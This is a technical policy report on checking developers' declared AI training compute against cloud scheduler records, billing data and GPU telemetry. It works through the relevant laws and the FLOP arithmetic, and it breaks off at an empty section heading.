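# Auditing cloud scheduler records and accelerator logs to verify declared training compute

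## What a declaration of training compute claims and who could check it

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to make an AI model. Since 2023, several governments have used it to decide which models deserve scrutiny, because a developer can estimate it before the model exists and it roughly indicates how capable the model will be. Regulators have so far had to take the developer's figure largely on trust. But the company that operates the hardware meters its use and often bills for it, and these routine records could confirm or contradict the figure. An audit of training compute compares the developer's declaration with the operator's records.

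### From parameters and tokens to a number of operations

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the developer feeds the model text as tokens (words or parts of words), measures how badly it predicted each next token, and adjusts the parameters so that it predicts a little better. In inference, which comes after training, the model answers users and its parameters stay fixed. Both consist overwhelmingly of multiplications and additions, which run on accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the number of FLOPs performed in training.

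For most language models the count follows from two quantities, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, give the reasoning. Running one token through the model costs about 2N FLOP, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust every parameter afterwards costs about twice as much again, 4N. That makes 6N per token, and over the whole run:

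C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 23 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.3 × 10^13), or about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The formula leaves out some of the work, mainly the part that grows with the length of the texts, but this usually matters little. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count, a gap of about 6%. Using the wrong N can cause a larger error. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on any given token, so for these models N has to be the number of active parameters, not the total.

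The operator of the hardware would not normally know N or D, and developers may regard both as trade secrets, but the operator does know how many chips ran and for how long. The same total can therefore also be calculated by multiplying the number of accelerators by the running time, the chip's peak calculation rate, and utilization, which is the share of that peak the job achieved. Erben and colleagues put utilization in language-model training typically between 20% and 60%. At 40% utilization on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak near 10^15 FLOP per second, the 400-billion-parameter model needs about 38 million accelerator-hours (an accelerator-hour is one accelerator allocated for one hour). On 16,384 of these chips, the number Meta used for Llama 3.1, the job would take about fourteen weeks and would be easy to see in anyone's records.

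### The laws that use the figure

The most detailed duties come from the European Union's AI Act. In the Act, "provider" means the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. This report calls that company the "developer" and uses "provider" only for the company that operates the data center hardware.

Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The example above is more than five times that threshold. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Since then, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global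 turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out what a developer has to declare. They do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. The Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before the main training run begins, so the first declaration is often a forecast, made before there are any records to compare it with. The declaration gives the estimate to two significant digits and describes the method used. The developer may use any method, provided it judges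 the result accurate to within 30%.

That margin is large for a developer near the threshold. A developer whose honest estimate is 8 × 10^24 may actually have used 1.04 × 10^25, and an auditor could not call the estimate false because of that difference alone.

Erben and colleagues point out that the Act also requires developers of general-purpose models below the notification threshold to keep technical documentation covering the computational resources used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model requires at least 10^23 FLOP of training compute. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement.

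Auditors will have more trouble with the rules on what to count than with the threshold. The European Commission wants developers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not public, even if some samples are discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers may leave out compute used for evaluations, exploratory research, training auxiliary models (such as those that score a model's answers during training), and calculations that the chips repeat only to save memory.

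The items on that list do not correspond neatly to what happens on the hardware. Generating synthetic data is inference and looks like inference. Training an auxiliary model looks like any other training but need not count. Repeated calculations take real chip time. An honest declaration can therefore be higher or lower than the total from a perfect set of hardware records, and an auditor needs the developer's own breakdown before they can conclude much from a gap.

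California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward). The 400-billion-parameter example reaches only 55% of the threshold, so its developer could have to notify the EU about the model without having any duties for it under SB 53. The duties also differ from the EU's. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), SB 53 requires certain developers to publish how they govern and reduce risk, be open about how they assess catastrophic risk, and report safety incidents. These duties do not include reporting a compute figure, even though compute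 determines which models the law covers.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It too defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer." Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the March 2026 amendment replaced a compute-based definition of that term with California's test of more than $500 million in annual revenue.

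None of these laws gives the hardware provider a standing duty to report its customers' training runs, but an earlier American measure, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, did. It set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP for developers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, describe how cloud companies were to verify the identity of foreign customers and tell the government when one of them trained a highly capable model. The order was revoked in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on self-reported figures. None has built an independent technical way to check that a figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run.

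### "This run used X" and "no other large run took place"

Ansari's two gaps correspond to two different claims. The positive claim is that a run used a stated amount of compute, such as 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The negative claim is that no undeclared run exceeded the limit. Developers put the positive claim in writing, but they mostly make the negative one by staying silent, since the AI Act doesn't require a developer to notify anyone if it has nothing above the threshold. That silence also covers more than released products. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models a company keeps in-house may still fall under the Act.

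The clearest account of how the claims fit together comes from work on treaties. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, ask what an inspector would have to establish to be confident that a country or company had broken no rule on large-scale AI, by which they mean the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months. They divide the job into four subgoals:

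- **1A:** Declared uses of compute are accurate. The developer really did the training it describes, with the stated data, code and amount of compute.
- **1B:** Declared uses comply with the rules. The model passes a required safety test, for instance.
- **2A:** No large undeclared use took place in the data centers that the inspector knows about.
- **2B:** No large data center, or scattered collection of chips, exists that the inspector does not know about.

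The positive claim about a run's size falls under 1A, while the negative claim requires both 2A and 2B. 1B concerns what a model is like rather than how much compute went into it, so records of chips and hours are of little use there. A provider's records are relevant to 1A and 2A, but they cannot settle 2B because they cover only known data centers.

The positive claim is easier to test because the developer names a run, with its dates and cluster, and the auditor can ask for the matching entries. The developer also has a reason to help, since it wants the figure accepted. The auditor can cross-check the total by estimating it from both model size and hardware usage. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which these two estimates usually agreed and differed by at most a factor of two. The cross-check could miss a misstatement within that range, but it is much less likely to miss an error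 of a factor of ten.

The auditor can't ask for a record entry that proves the negative claim, because none exists. The auditor has to start from everything the hardware could have done and subtract every declared use that has been verified, until the unexplained remainder is too small to contain a forbidden run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the size that xAI's Memphis site reached in July 2024, offers 876 million accelerator-hours a year. At 40% utilization, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 7 million of them, or 0.8%, and a run of 10^26 needs about 8%. A 10% error in measuring the declared example run moves it from 5.5 × 10^25 to perhaps 5.0 or 6.1 × 10^25, which leaves it on the same side of both the European and the Californian thresholds. A 10% error in accounting for the whole cluster's annual capacity is larger than an entire run at California's limit.

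Checking the negative claim also involves more parties. An auditor can confirm one developer's run with that developer and its provider. To rule out other runs, the auditor needs an account of what every other large customer did with the same machines, and of what large customers did at every other provider. A large undeclared run may also be innocent, for example an experiment whose model the developer discarded, so finding one gives the auditor a reason to ask questions but does not yet show a violation.

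It would therefore be a mistake to put most of the effort into 1A just because it is tractable. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest subgoal, since an evader needs to get past only one and will choose the one where detection is least likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that auditors would catch 90% of false figures for declared runs but only 20% of undeclared runs. A rational evader would declare nothing, so the system's detection rate would be 20%, even if auditors raised the 90% to 99%. The principle is approximate, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't account for one kind of violation costing the evader more than another, or for an evader who combines smaller violations, such as some undeclared work in a known data center and some in a hidden one. To address combined violations, they suggest a buffer, such as setting the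 threshold for each subgoal at half the limit that the overall rule is meant to enforce.

### Who declares and who holds the records

This report refers to four parties. The developer trains the model and makes the declaration. The provider operates the hardware. A customer is an outside company that rents the provider's hardware, and the developer is often a customer. The auditor, who may be a regulator, an inspector or an independent firm, tests the declaration.

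Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that cloud providers act as record keepers and verifiers between developers and the state, much as banks do in controlling money laundering. Providers already collect data on how customers use their hardware, for billing and to keep the service running. Heim and colleagues argue that this non-confidential information is probably enough to tell what type of work a customer ran, such as large-scale training, and how much compute it used, without looking at the customer's code or data.

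How much an auditor gains from this depends on how the developer and the provider are related, and three arrangements are common.

In the simplest case, a developer rents hardware from an independent provider. The developer makes the declaration, the provider holds the records, and the two have opposed interests at least over the size of the bill. Provider records are most useful as evidence in this case, but each provider sees only its own share of a developer's work, and a developer can rent from several.

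Some providers train their own models. Google does this, and Meta uses its data centers mainly for itself. The same company then produces both the declaration and the records used to check it, and there is no invoice to an outside customer. Erben and colleagues concede that provider data may be less valuable when the developer and provider are closely integrated or the same firm. Heim and colleagues still want the rules to cover such firms, so that a company cannot avoid them by labeling its training as internal use or by not listing itself as a customer.

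The remaining arrangement is a dedicated site, where one developer uses all or most of a data center that another company runs. It resembles the exclusive partnerships between AI firms and large cloud companies that Heim and colleagues describe. The developer formally rents from a separate company, but the records may be split between the two. The operator will have the contract, the power readings and records of the machines' condition. If the developer has taken the whole site for a year, however, the bill need not list jobs separately, and the job-by-job history may be held by the developer, whose declaration is being checked. Contracts differ on this, so an auditor has to find out early which company runs the scheduler, the software that decides which job runs on which machines and when.

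## What schedulers and billing systems record

Engineers who train a large model submit the job to a scheduler, which starts it on free machines and keeps a record of it. Two widely used systems are Slurm, which comes from scientific supercomputing, and Kubernetes, which companies use to run all kinds of software across many machines. Their records and the provider's bills are the natural starting point for checking a declaration because they can show how many accelerators ran and for how long, which are two of the numbers in the hardware calculation.

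### One job from reservation to invoice

In the earlier example, a 400-billion-parameter model needs about 38 million accelerator-hours. Suppose a fictional developer, Northlake, trains it on 16,384 Nvidia H100s in 2,048 machines rented from a provider that runs Slurm. The field names below come from the *sacct* manual page by SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm. The sacct command displays past jobs.

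The first record is a reservation, made before the job starts. SchedMD defines a Slurm reservation as a set of resources set aside for one account, user or group for a given period. Northlake reserves 2,080 machines for fifteen weeks, including 32 spares. Every job that runs inside the reservation carries the reservation's name and number.

An engineer then submits the job, and Slurm records the user, account, submission time, command, requested resources and time limit. The job waits in the queue until Slurm can give it all 2,048 machines at once, because the machines work through each training step together. When the job starts, Slurm adds the start time, the number of accelerators and the name of every machine.

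Seven hours later a machine breaks. The others can't continue without it, so Slurm ends the job, notes the cause and the name of the broken machine, and puts the job back in the queue. On the next attempt the program loads its latest checkpoint (a saved copy of the half-trained model) and carries on. Slurm opens a new entry for that attempt under the old job number. The finished entry for the attempt that failed might look like this:

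| Field | Invented value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| JobID | 481207 | The job's number, which survives a restart |
| SLUID | (a long code) | Identifies this attempt only |
| User, Account | rmorgan, northlake | Who submitted the job, and the account it ran under |
| JobName | pt-main-v3 | A label that the engineer chose |
| Reservation | northlake-spring | The block of machines it ran in |
| SubmitLine | sbatch --nodes=2048 --gpus-per-node=8 pretrain.sh | The command that submitted it |
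| Submit | 2026-03-03T02:14:10 | When this attempt joined the queue |
| Start | 2026-03-03T02:26:30 | When the machines began work |
| End | 2026-03-03T09:38:30 | When the attempt stopped |
| Timelimit | 7-00:00:00 | Slurm would have stopped it after seven days |
| AllocTRES | gres/gpu=16384 (plus processors and memory) | Resources the job actually received |
| NodeList | gpu[0001-1310,1312-2049] | The 2,048 machines; number 1311 is away for repair |
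| State | NODE_FAIL | Why it stopped |
| FailedNode | gpu0877 | The machine that broke |
| Restarts | 212 | How often Slurm has restarted the job so far |

The attempt lasted 7 hours and 12 minutes, so it used about 118,000 accelerator-hours, or 0.3% of the run. The entry has no field for the model's size or the amount of training text. It also doesn't show how heavily the chips were used, because that requires measurements from the chips themselves.

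The provider's billing system multiplies the number of machines by hours and price. Depending on the contract, it may count the hours of the jobs or of the whole reservation. Northlake's reservation comes to 41.9 million accelerator-hours, about 9% more than the training requires, because it includes spare machines and the time between attempts. An auditor who used the invoiced hours in the hardware formula, at 40% utilization, would get 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP instead of the true 5.5 × 10^25. This error is well inside the 30% margin that the European Commission allows developers.

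Reading the job entries carelessly can produce a much larger error. Unless the user asks for duplicates, Slurm's display command shows only the latest attempt under each job number. An auditor who ran a default query on job 481207 could find 118,000 accelerator-hours and miss the 212 earlier attempts. The auditor could detect the gap from the restart count, but not from the submit time, which Slurm resets at each restart.

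Slurm's records also depend on how the cluster is configured. Administrators choose which resources Slurm tracks. The configuration that a user posted in SchedMD's *not enough job data stored in slurm database* (2023) lists processors, memory and GPUs. One setting makes a resource's allocation print as zero even though the job had it. Slurm can also fail to record that a job has stopped, which leaves an entry with no end time. SchedMD's repair command can set the end time equal to the start time, and the job then appears to have used no hours. All of this can happen without bad faith, so an auditor needs the configuration files as well as the entries.

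Kubernetes keeps a less detailed history of jobs. It runs programs in containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs, and groups the containers into pods. A job's entry includes its name and command, the number of pods now running, a start time and eventually a completion time. In the Kubernetes documentation, the sample entry for a job that calculates pi has an empty field for requested resources, so an auditor can't count on finding the number of accelerators there. The start time can also mislead because, according to the reference page for Kubernetes jobs, the system resets it whenever someone resumes a paused job. The time between start and completion therefore leaves out any work done before the last pause.

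### What published records show about training jobs

Several operators have published such records, mostly to help researchers design better schedulers. Google released job records from one of its clusters in 2011, and Microsoft released records from a GPU cluster for deep learning in 2019. Weng, Xiao and colleagues (2022) described two months of jobs on more than 6,000 GPUs at Alibaba. The Shanghai AI Laboratory later released AcmeTrace. *LM-SimBench* (2026) describes the contents of AcmeTrace and the Alibaba traces as scheduler logs, resource monitoring, timing and failure records, which is close to what an auditor would request. However, the published records have gaps. *ATLAS*, a cleaned dataset from an Alibaba system that handles hundreds of thousands of jobs a day, was created in response to the complaint that existing production traces either lacked true running times or were not public.

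*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) analyzes eleven months of Slurm records from two internal Meta clusters with a total of 24,000 Nvidia A100s. The records cover 4 million jobs and more than 150 million accelerator-hours, an average of under 40 accelerator-hours per job.

Jobs vary very widely around that average. More than 90% of them used less than one eight-GPU machine, yet together they took less than 10% of the GPU time. Jobs on 256 or more GPUs took 66% of the GPU time on the larger cluster and 52% on the smaller one. An auditor looking for a large run can therefore set most entries aside at first, unless someone has deliberately split the run into small jobs.

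Newer studies also find many small jobs. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s used exclusively by one language-model project. Small jobs were the most numerous, but a few large ones took most of the GPU time. As the project moved from initial training to refinement, the balance shifted toward medium-sized jobs. *BootSeer* (2025) counted more than 28,000 jobs in one week on one company's cluster, with an average request of about 25 GPUs per job.

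On Meta's larger cluster, 60% of jobs completed normally, 24% failed because the program returned an error, and 10% lost their machines to a higher-priority job. Hardware faults hit only 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs used 18.7% of the GPU time, because a job running on thousands of chips is more likely to have one break. The runs large enough to matter for a compute threshold therefore have the messiest records.

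### Why one training run can fill hundreds of entries

Meta's clusters stopped every job after seven days at most. Under that rule alone, Northlake's fourteen weeks of training would need fourteen entries.

Failures add far more. Kokolis and colleagues found that jobs on eight GPUs averaged 47.7 days between failures, while jobs on 1,024 GPUs averaged 7.9 hours. They project 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs, which would interrupt Northlake's run about 1,300 times, but they could test the projection only on jobs of up to 4,000 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, cites an actual run on about 16,000 GPUs that had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours. At that rate, Northlake's run would stop about 760 times, which is probably the better estimate.

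Engineers also stop jobs on purpose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17% of incidents across 778,135 language-model training jobs over three months were manual restarts to change code or data. One model on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days. After some restarts, the engineers went back several steps to check that the new code gave exactly the same results as the old. The scheduler's total includes the hours spent repeating those steps, but the formula 6 × N × D counts each token once. Training also moves through stages, for instance from general text to very long documents, and the number of machines can change between stages.

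But a run that breaks often may still leave few entries. ByteDance's recovery system keeps spare machines ready and can often restart the program without returning the remaining machines to the scheduler. In a test by Wan and colleagues on 16,384 GPUs, applying a code change in place took 65 seconds, while requeuing the whole job took 768 seconds, so a company has good reason to prefer the first method. Two production runs on 9,600 GPUs had 175 incidents in three months and 125 in one month, respectively, and the scheduler may have recorded only a fraction of those as separate jobs. The platform in *From Detection to Recovery* likewise tracks a training "session" that outlasts the individual containers.

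The same fourteen weeks of training could appear as a handful of entries or as more than a thousand, depending on the recovery software, so an auditor can infer almost nothing about the number of models from the number of entries. Kokolis and colleagues had to group jobs into what they call "job runs" before they could study long training, and the jobs in one group sometimes had different job numbers. An auditor has to do the same grouping and can't rely on the scheduler's numbering for it.

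A restarting job can also leave interruptions in other users' records. On Meta's clusters, one 1,024-GPU job failed and returned to the queue 35 times, pushing other jobs off their machines 548 times. If an auditor sees a burst of interrupted small jobs, the cause may be a single large job restarting.

### What the provider can see in each kind of service

All of these figures come from companies that ran the scheduler themselves. A provider that rents out whole machines often doesn't run it. Heim and colleagues explain that in a "bare metal" rental, where the customer gets the physical machine with none of the provider's software on it, the customer is responsible for all the software. That normally includes the scheduler, so the provider has a record of the allocation (which machines, for whom, from when to when) but not of the jobs run within it.

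If Northlake had rented its 2,080 machines this way, the provider could have recorded all fifteen weeks as one line of 41.9 million accelerator-hours. At 40% utilization, that would be enough for the declared run of 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP or for six separate models just below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The invoice would be the same in either case, and also if Northlake had trained nothing and used the machines to answer users' questions.

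| | Managed training service | Rented bare machines | Provider's internal cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the scheduler | Provider | Usually the customer | Provider |
| Machines and hours | Visible to provider | Visible to provider | Visible to provider |
| Jobs, failures and restarts | Visible to provider | Usually only the customer has them | Visible to provider |
| Measurements from inside the machines | Some providers collect them | Hard for the provider to collect | Visible to provider |
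| Invoice to an outside company | Yes | Yes | No |

The Japanese cluster is managed. Its owner, SAKURA internet, runs Slurm on it, which is how Konishi and colleagues could publish their tenant's job sizes. They built the service on one of the company's bare-metal products. Two SAKURA customers using much the same hardware could therefore leave very different records.

Meta keeps detailed records of its internal clusters. Besides logging jobs in Slurm, it runs health checks on every machine about every five minutes, so it can match a failed job to a broken part. But Meta is also the developer, so an auditor would have to test its declaration against records that Meta itself holds. The same problem arises with a customer that runs its own scheduler on bare machines.

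Even the bare allocation sets a ceiling, because a customer can't use more accelerator-hours than the provider allocated. It also lets an auditor check a job history that the customer supplies. If Northlake's own entries added up to 25 million accelerator-hours, the auditor could ask what the machines did for the other 17 million.

### Which records exist, and which a customer could alter

Heim and colleagues sorted the information that might help an auditor into five types. For each they asked whether providers already collect it and whether a customer could falsify it:

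| Type of record | Examples | Already collected? | Could a customer alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it, by giving false details |
| Billing records | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Very hard or impossible |
| Cluster-level measurements | Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes | To some extent, by changing the workload, probably at a cost in performance |
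| Machine-level measurements | Activity of accelerator cores, memory traffic | By some providers | To some extent, again at a probable cost |
| Workload details | Code, data, training settings | No | Unclear; depends on how they are collected |

The 2024 assessment draws on conversations and on public material such as the privacy policies of large and small providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and CoreWeave. It shows what providers said they collected, which is weaker evidence than an inspection of their logs.

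Billing records are the hardest for a customer to falsify because the provider creates them and the customer never handles them. A provider that wanted to help hide a run could still change them. They are also among the least informative records in the table. The number of accelerators and the network setup that a customer orders can suggest large-scale training, as Heim and colleagues note, but they don't show what the customer did with the hardware.

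The "No" for workload details is probably too firm where the provider runs the scheduler. Slurm can store every job's full script and the settings it ran with if an administrator turns that on. Nielsen (2026), in *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05*, warned other administrators that these stored scripts used to pile up without limit. A training script may contain the model's size or the data's location. These details could help an auditor a great deal, but they are the sort of confidential material that Heim and colleagues wanted auditors to do without.

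### How long the records last

By default, Slurm keeps entries for jobs and reservations indefinitely, according to *slurmdbd.conf*, SchedMD's manual page for Slurm's database settings. But an administrator can set a limit as short as a few hours, and Slurm then deletes older entries without keeping a copy unless archiving, which is off by default, is turned on. Totals for each account have a separate limit and can outlast the entries for individual jobs.

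*can't lengthen my jobs log* (Abignail, 2020) gives settings meant to keep one site's Slurm job records for twelve months, reservations for one month and account totals for twenty-four months. With these settings, Slurm should also copy old job entries to archive files before deleting them. Abignail asked for help because the job list seemed to empty itself after about a day. The records may still have been in the database, since Slurm's display command searches only from midnight onward unless the user gives a start date. An auditor who left out the start date could wrongly conclude that the records were gone.

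Kubernetes clusters keep records for less time. Kubernetes' *Automatic Cleanup for Finished Jobs* describes a timer that deletes a finished job's entry and the objects that depend on it. The design document, Kubernetes' *KEP-592*, specifies that the entry is not deleted automatically if the timer is unset, and that a setting of zero makes it expire as soon as the job finishes. Kubernetes also issues short messages about cluster activity, called events, which would help to reconstruct failures and restarts. Platform9's *Kubernetes Event Disappears After 60mins* explains that these are kept for one hour by default. A fuller audit log exists, but the security company Trend Micro points out that it is off by default and recommends keeping it for a minimum of 30 days, which is less than a third of Northlake's training time.

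Heim and colleagues found that commercial cloud providers typically keep records for as long as regulations or their own business require, and that their policies differ by type of record.

These retention periods are short compared with the AI Act's timetable. If a developer with until August 2027 to comply trained its model in early 2025, an auditor might want records two and a half years old. On Abignail's settings, the database would no longer hold the job entries or the account totals. An archive file might still contain the job entries, but not the totals. Invoices have the least detail but probably last longer, since providers must keep financial records.

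*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that data centers keep a registry of what their chips do, which outsiders could verify. An unpurged Slurm database is already a rough version of such a registry. For a declared run, a regulator could preserve these records without new technology, because the developer's notice to the Commission can arrive while training is still under way, and the regulator could then ask the provider to stop deleting them. The Commission receives no such notice for an undeclared run, so those records will survive only if a rule already requires every large provider to keep them.

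## From accelerator telemetry to an amount of computation

To convert the accelerator-hours in scheduler and billing records into FLOP, an auditor also needs the utilization. The examples so far have assumed 40%, but a provider can often measure it, because accelerators contain counters that track how busy their circuits are.

### What the chips report

Operators of Nvidia chips usually read this telemetry with one of two tools. NVML is a library that provides basic readings such as power and memory use. DCGM, which the operator installs separately, adds counters for individual parts of the chip. The most useful counters cover the tensor cores, circuits that only multiply blocks of numbers and add up the results. Training a language model consists almost entirely of these multiplications. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn et al., 2026), a study by Nvidia engineers,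 reports that they account for 99.8% of the FLOP in one common type of model layer.

| Reading | What it measures | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The chip's draw in watts | NVML, DCGM |
| Memory used | How much of the chip's memory is full | NVML, DCGM |
| Clock | The speed at which the cores are running | NVML, DCGM |
| "GPU utilization" | Share of time in which any program was running on the chip | NVML |
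| Core activity | Share of time in which a core had work assigned, averaged over all cores | DCGM |
| Tensor activity | Share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were active | DCGM |
| Memory traffic | Share of cycles in which data moved to or from the chip's memory | DCGM |
| Link traffic | Data per second to other chips (NVLink) and to the rest of the machine (PCIe) | DCGM, partly NVML |

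The DCGM counter definitions follow the *Profiling* chapter of NVIDIA's DCGM manual. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer part of NVML that provides core and tensor readings without DCGM on H100s and later chips.

DCGM takes one reading per second by default and can take up to ten, with very little overhead. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine NVML values once a second on nine GPU models without measurably slowing the work. They report that Nsight Compute, a debugging tool that examines programs in much finer detail, adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. That slowdown makes it impractical to leave on during a fourteen-week training run.

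An auditor can't assume that a provider has kept the tensor readings. DCGM needs administrator rights to collect them, and some systems leave them off by default. NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics* explains how to turn them on in Run:ai, its software for allocating GPUs. NVIDIA also recommends pausing the counters while engineers use a debugging tool. DCGM returns blank values during the pause, so a gap in the record may have an innocent explanation.

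Where the readings exist, the auditor has to connect them to a job. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the company's fleet-monitoring software collects, including each machine's host name, each GPU's serial number and the clock speed over time. The auditor can match the host names with the machines listed in the job accounting record.

*CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, uses a different method for Google's TPUs. It takes the number of FLOP from profiling traces, in which Google's XLA compiler attaches a count to individual events. Adding up these counts gives a total without assuming a utilization rate. But a trace covers only the period that somebody chose to record, so the total is a sample of the computation performed.

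### Why "GPU utilization" overstates computation

GPU utilization, the reading that most monitoring screens show, is the least useful one for estimating computation. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* reference page defines it as the percentage of time in which one or more programs were executing, over a sample period of between a sixth of a second and a second. A program that kept only one of an H100's 132 cores busy would therefore produce a reading of 100%.

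*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) compares GPU utilization with the calculation rate achieved in almost 3,000 training runs on six models of GPU. When training on one text at a time, the Nvidia chips showed 40% to 55% GPU utilization but achieved only about 1% of their peak calculation rate. With 128 texts at a time, GPU utilization was near 90% and the chips achieved 28% to 44% of peak. An AMD chip showed 100% GPU utilization throughout. An auditor who multiplied peak rate by GPU utilization would therefore overstate the computation two- or threefold in fairly efficient training, and about fortyfold or more in the worst case.

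Core activity is better but still counts a core that is waiting for data. Pedersen and colleagues start from tensor activity instead and correct it for clock speed:

utilization ≈ tensor activity × (actual clock ÷ top clock)

The correction for clock speed matters because the peak rate in a chip's specification assumes the top clock, which is 1,830 MHz for an H100's tensor cores, and chips slow down when they get hot or draw too much power. If the tensor cores were active in 44% of cycles at an average of 1,665 MHz, utilization was 40% (44% × 1,665 / 1,830). Other parts of the H100 can run at 1,980 MHz, and an auditor who mistakenly used that figure as the top clock would get 37%.

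### How accurate the counters are

Pedersen and colleagues first tested the formula on 3,500 matrix multiplications of known size, across two generations of chip. Its estimates were typically off by one to three percentage points, and were mostly too high. The main reason is padding. Tensor cores work on blocks of fixed size, and the software fills incomplete blocks with zeros, so the chip performs more multiplications than the mathematics requires. For large matrices with convenient dimensions, the extra work averaged 2% to 3%.

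The method did less well on real training jobs. The study compared the counters with the utilization that developers' own software had calculated for 608 training jobs on H100s. The two differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, which is a lot when average utilization was only 25%. Agreement was better for larger jobs, which matter most to an auditor. In every group of jobs using 768 or more chips, the average difference was below five points. Nvidia's engineers were testing a method for Nvidia's own chips, but they report the poor results along with the good ones.

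Some of the disagreement came from the developers' software. For one job on 288 chips, the software calculated a utilization of 54%, while the counters gave 26%. The software overstated the size of part of the model and so overcounted FLOP about threefold. After the correction it gave 18%, still below the counters' 26%. A developer who relied on the faulty formula could have declared three times the true figure in good faith, far outside the European Commission's 30% margin. The counters would have revealed the mistake because they don't depend on anyone's description of the model.

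Frequent sampling adds little accuracy. A single clock reading is a snapshot and can mislead, but with a reading every 30 seconds, the sampling error over 50 minutes was below 0.22 points. The auditor does need the clock correction. When Wassermann and colleagues compared raw core-activity readings on H100s with measurements from a detailed profiler, the readings were off by 28 points on average. Correcting for clock speed and idle time cut the average error to 2.3 points. They used scientific programs that were less steady than AI training, so the uncorrected error in a large training run would probably be smaller than 28 points.

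### The ceiling and the measured estimate

Heim and colleagues distinguish two ways to estimate how much compute a customer used. A theoretical estimate uses what the hardware could have done, and an empirical estimate uses measurements of what it did. The simplest theoretical estimate is the earlier hardware calculation without utilization, which gives an upper limit. Multiplying that limit by the measured utilization gives the empirical estimate.

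Suppose another developer rents 20,000 H100s for 90 days and declares the same amount of training compute as Northlake, 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, and the chip's peak for 16-bit numbers is 989 trillion FLOP per second. The provider's counters give an average utilization of 40%:

ceiling = 20,000 × (7.776 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP

measured estimate = 1.5 × 10^26 × 0.40 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

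The ceiling requires only billing data, but it can't show that the run stayed below California's threshold of 10^26, because the hardware could have performed 1.5 times that much computation. The measured estimate can show this, because the chips would have had to average 65% utilization to reach 10^26. Even if the counters were off by five percentage points, utilization was at most 45%, which corresponds to 6.9 × 10^25.

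The same arithmetic is a useful check on rules of thumb. Heim and colleagues suggest that a developer needs around 60,000 H100s at 34% utilization to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. With the 16-bit peak used here and the same utilization, that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time, and 38,000 would be enough to reach 10^26.

Both estimates are upper limits on the declared run, because the hardware may also have done other work. They also measure different quantities. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compared several model designs trained on 64 GPUs. One design learned more per FLOP over much of the comparison, but toward the end another did better per unit of hardware capacity consumed, because it kept the chips busier. A threshold in FLOP concerns the operations performed, while a bill for chip time is closer to the capacity consumed.

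### What utilization large runs achieve

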